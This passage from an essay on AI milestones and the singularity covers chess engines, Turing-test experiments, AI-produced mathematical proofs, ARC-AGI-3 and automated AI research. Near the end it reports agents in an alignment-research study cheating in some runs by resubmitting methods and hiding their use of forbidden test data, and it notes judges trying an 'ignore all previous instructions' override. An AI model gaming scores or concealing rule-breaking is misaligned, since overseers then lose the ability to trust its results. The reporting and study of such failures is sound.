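Moravec rated each skill by the smallest general-purpose computer that could reproduce it. By that measure, Deep Blue sets an upper limit on the computing that championship chess requires, and better programs lower the limit. This limit is very little evidence of how much computing it would take to match the rest of the brain.

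A program's method can also increase the amount of computing it uses, as AlphaZero's did. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but it ran each one through a large neural network. It used four TPUs, and DeepMind compared each to a Titan V, a graphics card closely related to the V100 (about 10¹⁴ operations per second). Together, the four TPUs could do roughly a hundred times as many operations per second as Moravec credited to Deep Blue.

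### Two forecasts about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the forecast. The victory took forty years, and much of the delay came from hardware. In 1962 an MIT program, the first to play regular chess credibly, examined 1,100 positions a second. Deep Blue was about 180,000 times as fast. Moravec credited the rise of computer chess to a handful of good ideas, but above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences that machines could explore. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". That description is generous, since the date was off by thirty years,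 but he was right that a computer would become champion.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to discuss poetry. After the 1996 match, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved this. Deep Blue played superbly, but it couldn't answer a beginner's question such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

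A fast enough machine can play championship chess without the general abilities people bring to the game. People use memory, planning and abstraction in chess because they have only one brain for everything. Hofstadter had assumed that a task so hard for people must need a general mind, but pocket calculators could already do hard sums without one.

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, identify Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis expected that a later program might overcome this advantage within chess, as one did the following year, but argued that the ability to abstract would still make a reasoner far more adaptable. Deep Blue's second match doesn't refute that, because it didn't test adapting to anything outside chess.

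Hofstadter's reaction changed over time. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in an interview quoted in Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think*. He thought the machine revealed nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard. At a 2014 meeting at Google, he admitted his chess prediction had been "dead wrong". By 2023 he counted the defeats of Kasparov and of leading Go players among the events that had undermined his beliefs about the mind, and he found the pace of progress terrifying.

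### Moved goalposts or a poor test?

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. PBS's *Watson wins computer beats human trivia champs* (2011) reported that sceptics had played down Deep Blue's win because chess is "essentially complex math problems". Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016) dismissed the earlier wins at chess and *Jeopardy!* as calculating every possible move or rote learning, and described Go as the game that needed creativity and intuition.

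Fortune's description was wrong about both machines. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and Deep Blue would have needed more than 10³¹ years to examine them all. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. In Go, Lee had likewise thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities, until he saw its 37th move in the second game and decided that it was creative.

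Sceptics who name a feat as proof of intelligence, and then drop it without saying what the machine still lacks, are moving the goalposts. Hofstadter, by contrast, was clearly right to give up the link he had made between championship chess and general intelligence, because Deep Blue played championship chess without being generally intelligent. He had also avoided this kind of AI since early in his career, because he wanted programs that explained thinking.

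The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. Distillations contrasts the psychologist Charles Spearman, who held that one must judge a person's abilities together, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defined general intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Deep Blue fails Spearman's standard completely but could partly meet Goertzel's. Spearman's standard is the relevant one for human-level AI, and by that standard a single game was always a poor test. Still, anyone who wrongly thought that chess, and then Go, required a general mind should be less confident when naming the next task that does.

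### What carries over from a game

The matches show that machines can far outplay people at tasks with fixed rules and a clear result. AlphaGo Zero reached that level without human examples. This matters for the singularity because a system that only imitates people might stall near the human level, and Chalmers's argument depends on machines surpassing it.

Self-play works so well in games partly because the program has the exact rules, can easily play millions of practice games, and gets a clear result at the end of each one. A company deciding whether to launch a product has none of these advantages.

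Skill in one game also didn't transfer to another. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong, but only its learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy trained on chess could not play shogi. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly. Watson's design was more flexible, since IBM also ran it on a standard research test of question answering, but IBM's engineers had to adapt it.

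None of these systems designed a better machine either, which is the ability Good's intelligence explosion depends on. Self-play changes only the numbers inside the network, while people design the learning method, the network's structure and the chips. It resembles recursive self-improvement only in that each network helps to train a stronger one. DeepMind's researchers made two design changes in AlphaGo Zero that the program could not have made through self-play. A newer type of network raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead should win about 999 games in 1,000.

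## What did passing for human in conversation show?

Chess and Go each test one skill, but a conversation can cover almost any subject. Turing saw this as an advantage when he proposed testing machines by talking to them.

### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with one that an experiment could answer. He started from a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man plays. Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which a machine and a person both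 claim to be human, and the machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imaginary contestant takes half a minute to add the numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, presumably on purpose. Turing noted that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, so a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass for human.

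Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game so well that a typical judge, after five minutes of questioning, would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The forecast combined a behavioural threshold with a computing threshold, which was for memory. Turing thought existing machines were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer.

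Turing expected that a machine would need at most a tenth of the brain's memory to pass for human in conversation, because he suspected that most of the brain's storage held visual memories. He cited estimates of that storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits.

Filling that memory was the hard part. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years to fill it. He suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. The programs that eventually passed did learn most of what they knew, but from written text rather than a teacher.

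### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and fitting them into stock replies. Korb (2014), in *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?*, called it arguably the first program to pass the Turing test, because Weizenbaum's secretary typed to it believing she was talking to him. But she had no reason to be suspicious, whereas a judge in Turing's game knows one of the contestants is a machine.

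Suspicious judges were harder to fool. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in the three-player game. Rounds lasted 5 to 25 minutes, and no program ever won the $25,000, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

In June 2014 the press reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and convinced 33 per cent of its judges that it was human after five minutes. Turing had forecast that by the year 2000 judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and the organisers used this as the pass mark, which Eugene met because its judges were right only 67 per cent of the time. Turing had meant the 70 per cent figure as a guess about progress. His own standard was whether judges would be wrong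 as often with a machine in the game as they were when it was played between a man and a woman.

The choice of character was also a problem. Judges expect a 13-year-old writing in a second language to misunderstand questions and know little about the world, so they forgive answers that would expose a program posing as an adult. Korb pointed out that programs fool people more easily when they imitate someone with a narrow range of behaviour. An earlier program, PARRY, had fooled people by imitating a paranoid schizophrenic.

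### GPT-4.5 and the three-party test

The first convincing pass came from an experiment whose results appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the program as the human.

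| Program | All judges | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person, which is more than it needed to pass. They picked Meta's LLaMA-3.1 about as often as the people it competed against. The experiment included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, and most of them recognized it as a machine.

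The ELIZA row also shows that Turing's 70 per cent is a weak pass mark. Judges from Prolific correctly identified the human in 73 per cent of their games against ELIZA, so a 1960s script came within three points of meeting his forecast.

His estimate of the memory needed was too low for the method that worked. The largest LLaMA-3.1 model, which was used in this test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, which is 6,500 times his estimate but within the range he gave for a brain.

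Every language model's prompt stated that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and included some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. These instructions raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without improving its knowledge of the world or its ability to reason.

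Jones and Bergen replied that all programs need instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by admitting what it is. They also argued that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because in a three-party test the program has to seem more human than a real person does. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine passed, but the real people had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledged that these people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

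The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were about style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude and they didn't expect an AI to be. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate.

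### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes is little time for two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. These judges all came from Prolific, and in the five-minute games Prolific judges had chosen LLaMA-3.1 65 per cent of the time and ELIZA 27 per cent. The extra time may therefore have helped judges a little against LLaMA-3.1 and ELIZA, but they still did no better than guessing when they had to tell either language model from a human.

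Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with no time limit. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and excluded computer scientists and philosophers as players, since Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. In 37 games, only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. The researchers suspected that models had passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. The 15-minute games are evidence against this, and GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, so the choice of model may matter more than the time limit.

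A Finnish experiment makes that more likely. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They also let the model write its own role instructions, which makes it less likely that the result was due to a researcher's clever prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be nearly two in three, but even that is far below the 36 out of 37 in Temtsin's experiment.

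The Finnish judges went wrong mainly when they judged by language, which misled them more often than not. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a person. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

Judges with inside knowledge of a subject may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and slang of climbing right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Nobody seems to have run a large test with AI experts as judges. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate than the others.

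Software can do much better than people on the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The human judges had been right 55 per cent of the time, while GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89 per cent of the time. So the programs' text still differed from human text in ways the judges didn't notice. GPTZero recognises a particular kind of machine, though, and was right only 59 per cent of the time on ELIZA.

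Typed tests also leave out how a machine sounds. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, listeners judged the best system in English to be human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. Turing specified typing so that voices wouldn't affect the result, which is reasonable if the aim is to test thinking. But a pass in text is little evidence of whether a machine could replace someone on the telephone.

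### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The loser's side pays $20,000 to charity: the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does, according to Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*. The two men agreed on a much harder test than anyone has yet run. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, sets out the procedure:

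1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human contestants. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, each have a seat, and together they pick the third member.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text, for two hours each.
3. Each judge then says whether each contestant is human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people.

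The computer must meet both conditions. If the judges decided by tossing coins, it would fool two or more of them half the time, so the scoring doesn't make the test strict. The test is hard because the interviews last two hours and Kapor has a say in choosing the judges. In Jones and Bergen's longest games, a judge who divided the time equally spent seven and a half minutes with each contestant, a sixteenth of what the bet allows.

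Kapor expected computers to fail because they don't understand subtle human experiences and emotions. But Jones and Bergen found that, in short games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to tell a computer from a person, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model has plenty to imitate. The rock climbers' test gives Kapor more support, since the model failed there on the things people learn by climbing.

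The bet is still open. Kurzweil dismissed Eugene Goostman in 2014 and published a transcript to show its failings, even though accepting it would have helped him win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Barnett (2020) put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they have given Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. On a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median forecast at Metaculus (2022) was May 2029, months before the bet's deadline.

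Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test under proper rules as proof of human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted by AI Impacts, he wrote that passing would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He reasons that a judge with enough time can ask about anything, and so would eventually find any serious gap in a machine's abilities. He still puts the singularity at 2045, when he expects people to have merged with AI. In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted by the blogger Wink, superhuman AI helps people build the brain–computer interfaces for this, so passing the test is only an early step.

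Korb thought a genuine pass would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity", because people could set such a machine to work on improving itself, as Good had proposed. But passing the test wouldn't show that the machine could do that work, since very few adults could design a better AI system, though nearly all can pass for human in conversation. The machine would also need an AI researcher's abilities, and even the bet's rules don't require the judges to look for those.

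### A test of gullibility?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, rejects the test. In the 2026 Live Science article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He argues that it measures what it takes for a person to decide that an AI is intelligent, which changes as people get used to machines. He also considers typed text a very limited way to judge intelligence.

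Jones and Bergen's results strongly support him. ELIZA, which understands nothing, fooled judges about as often as GPT-4o did without a persona, although GPT-4o is far more capable. GPT-4.5 doubled its score by changing its manner. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a contestant matches the judge's idea of a human, which is why a machine can beat real people at it.

Calling this "human" gullibility is slightly unfair, however, because the persona also misled a machine judge. Hager and colleagues asked language models to pick out the human from the transcripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time when the program had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one, while people's accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. The problem therefore lies partly in using conversation to judge, whether the judge is a person or a machine.

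The behavioural reply to Seth is that the strength of the test depends on the judge. Turing thought that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A judge who has hours can ask a contestant to explain a joke, then change the joke, then ask for a proof and look for the mistake in it. No stock of prepared replies could cover every such sequence, so a program that passes must be able to do much of what the judge asks. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) therefore recommends longer conversations, voice and video, and unpredictable turns. Participants in its own version of the test also received bonuses.

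That reply works for a test like Kurzweil and Kapor's, but it is weaker for the passes so far, in which most judges never asked a hard question. The Finnish games were long enough, but only 14 per cent of the exchanges were about what language models can and can't do.

Harder questions would also bring back the problem Turing saw with arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that judges were often right when they chose a contestant as human because it didn't know something. A program that can answer difficult questions in law, medicine and mathematics within seconds would have to pretend it can't in order to pass. The test therefore can't measure ability above the human level, and a superintelligence could pass only by hiding most of what it can do.

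### Why conversation came early

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, including conversations, so their training rewards something close to sounding like a person. A few minutes of small talk also requires only a few short messages, with no plan to carry out and no outcome to check. The other player may mistake a slightly vague reply for shyness.

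Other abilities leave less of a written record, or need more than a plausible next sentence. A climber's sense of fear comes from climbing, and text captures little of the timing and tone of speech. Seth notes that AI systems are very good at tasks such as coding and mathematical proofs, but much worse at common-sense reasoning and acting in the physical world. The AI researcher David McAllester predicted that easy conversation with machines would come before machines that improve themselves, and the first part has come true. GPT-4.5 could pass for a student among students, but the judges never asked it to do a student's coursework or a professor's research.

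## Do machines that prove theorems and do research meet the definitions?

In 2009 McAllester described two milestones to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who recorded them on his blog. One was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers. The other was the "AI chain reaction", when a computer could turn itself into a better one, which would then do the same. McAllester said the singularity might come within a couple of decades. He also thought that machines would need the chain reaction before they could do everything people can.

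McAllester and Good both expected machine-made improvement to drive the singularity, but Good put the events in the opposite order. He argued that a machine would first surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, and that its improvements would then lead to further improvements. The AI results of 2026 are evidence about both steps.

### How a chain reaction grows

Whether a chain reaction speeds up or dies away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let A stand for the ability of the best AI systems at AI research, starting at 1, and suppose that nothing else affects how fast they improve:

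dA/dt = Aᵏ

The left side is the speed at which A grows. This is Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, with k in place of φ and a g of 1. If k is 1, the solution is again exponential, A = eᵗ. For any other k, it is

A = (1 + (1 − k)t)^(1/(1 − k))

With time in years, the formula gives these waits for each doubling of ability:

| Growth in ability | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 1½ |
|---|---|---|---|
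| From 1 to 2 | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.59 years |
| From 2 to 4 | 1.17 years | 0.69 years | 0.41 years |
| From 4 to 8 | 1.66 years | 0.69 years | 0.29 years |
| All later doublings together | No limit | No limit | 0.71 years |

When k is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth is slower than exponential. When k is 1½, each takes about 0.7 times as long, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly two years.

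In research, k combines two effects. Better AI systems work faster, but each improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out. Suppose that doubling a system's ability doubles its research speed. If a 10 per cent gain then takes twice as much work as it did before the doubling, the effects cancel and k is 1. If it takes only 1.4 times as much work, k is 1½, and if it takes 2.8 times as much, k is ½. k can also change over time. It could be above 1 while AI systems take over one research task after another, then fall when they reach a task they can't speed up.

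A reader of Fortnow's post raised an objection that would rule out the whole process. A machine that can build a second machine can also simulate it, so the second can do nothing that the first couldn't do by itself. But the simulation may be hopelessly slow, as the same reader acknowledged. Someone with a pencil could in principle work through every step of a language model's calculation, but a single answer would take more than a lifetime.

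### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has gone furthest beyond what humans had achieved. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It says that all the zeros that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove this, but its attempt raised the share of those zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

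The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran it through several checking programs. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that separate checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

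According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a comparable result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there, and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

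Claude did mathematics that its partner couldn't yet follow, but a person chose the problem, saw which old proof to imitate and worked out how to adapt it. People may also have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without it, and mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November, according to Williams.

People had a smaller part in another of the year's famous results, though how much smaller is in dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).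 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out. In November, with a great deal of help from AI, he and Alpöge released a stronger proof, in which the flow blows up without any outside force.

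Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that one mathematician compared OpenAI's result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison understates the range of the new systems, because Deep Blue played only chess. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has produced results in fields as far apart as group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios that Claude's earlier work on the Riemann problem was already interesting research, rather than solving problems that someone feeds into a machine.

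Few people expected this so soon. Professional forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In a post that Williams quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

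Williams takes the warning seriously but offers another reading, in which the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible because a proof in Lean, like a game of Go, has a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of attempts. Guests can't rate a wedding until it is over, and a program can't repeat the same wedding millions of times to learn from it.

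### Unfamiliar games and ten tasks

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so a fair test should include tasks the machine hasn't practised. The non-profit ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. It consists of small, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. By 24 July 2026, the top score was 30.2 per cent, according to Live Science.

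In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher figure is probably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that measure to keep separating people from machines.

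ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The comparison is also with about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles, whereas Good required a machine to surpass anyone "however clever".

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, have bet on a broader list of ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus counted no more than two that AI could do in the summer of 2026. He wrote before that autumn's proofs, and the count has probably risen since.

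One task is to convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI can now do this even for very hard proofs. Claude converted the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Another task is to learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it, and GPT-6 Astra has come close to that on ARC-AGI-3. A third is to make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could reasonably count as one if Buckmaster's account of its origin is wrong. The Riemann proof is at least as important, but Alpöge was too closely involved for it to count.

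Five tasks depend mainly on reliability: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without errors, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. Current models can often do these tasks, but one invented case ruins a brief. The last two tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and no AI has convincingly done either.

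Machines have therefore done one of the ten tasks, and a generous judge might count two more. Marcus is right that this falls far short of Good's definition. Even a machine that did all ten would not meet it, because it would only have to equal the best people, and only at those tasks.

### AI systems that study AI

A chain reaction might not need such a broad machine. McAllester's version requires only a system good enough at improving AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But in August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and looked after the computing equipment, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

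Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI had recently used AI agents to rewrite the networking software of its data centres. He was unimpressed, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run. But programmers who use a compiler still decide what to write, and recent experiments have tested whether AI systems can take over some of those decisions.

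The most successful one concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small language models, including deception and flattery of the user. For each fault, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
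2. Five others each proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result before trying again.

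The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model passes 60 per cent of a test and training raises that to 80, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together. A method that closed none of the gap on one test therefore scored zero, even if it did well on the others.

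The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $130 for that time, excluding chips. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

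Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, thirty runs started from a human idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose. The human ideas brought no improvement, so the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point, at least for faults that existing tests can measure.

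In an experiment closer to a chain reaction, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 act as the researcher and train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. One AI system had helped finish another, but people chose which faults to study and how to measure them. Nobody tested whether the improved model was a better researcher.

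The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid their use of forbidden test data. The researchers caught and excluded these cases. Without people in the loop, a false result that the monitor missed could shape the next system, which might then do the monitoring.

### Choosing what to work on

Chen's agents could use a score to identify good ideas. Most research has no such score, so someone must judge a proposal before spending months on it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Other researchers would agree with them on an estimated 77 per cent.

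Random guessing would match Fable 5's score about one time in 25, and since many models took the test, the best result might have been luck. Newer models have not improved on that score. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. The great advances in mathematics came in the same months, so skill at proving theorems doesn't seem to bring good judgement about research.

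People find this hard too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals. The benchmark reaches 77 per cent agreement by keeping only judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion, and pairs whose scores were far apart, so the cases on which the models did badly were the clearer ones.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared machines' research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Six models read the research published up to 2025 in four areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They found the right general directions but rarely the specific approaches that people went on to use. A proposal might differ from the papers because it is better than anything people in the field thought of. However, when experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals trailed most on expected chance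 of success, and those containing ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

### Can faster research sustain itself?

AI has now produced mathematics that people had long failed to produce, and it speeds up research that people direct. But no laboratory has demonstrated a self-sustaining loop of improvement. In such a loop, AI systems would choose what to try, test it and build the successful results into their successors without human help, and each generation would do this faster than the last.

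For science in general, the gain in speed is still modest. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more work. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to later stages, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for those who fund science.

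Such a delay could stop a chain reaction. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent reading, planning and writing code and 40 spent on an experiment that can't be sped up. An AI system that does the first part ten times faster cuts the project to 46 days, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to 40. Beyond that point, greater ability no longer speeds up research, so if each improvement is also harder to find than the last, k falls below 1.

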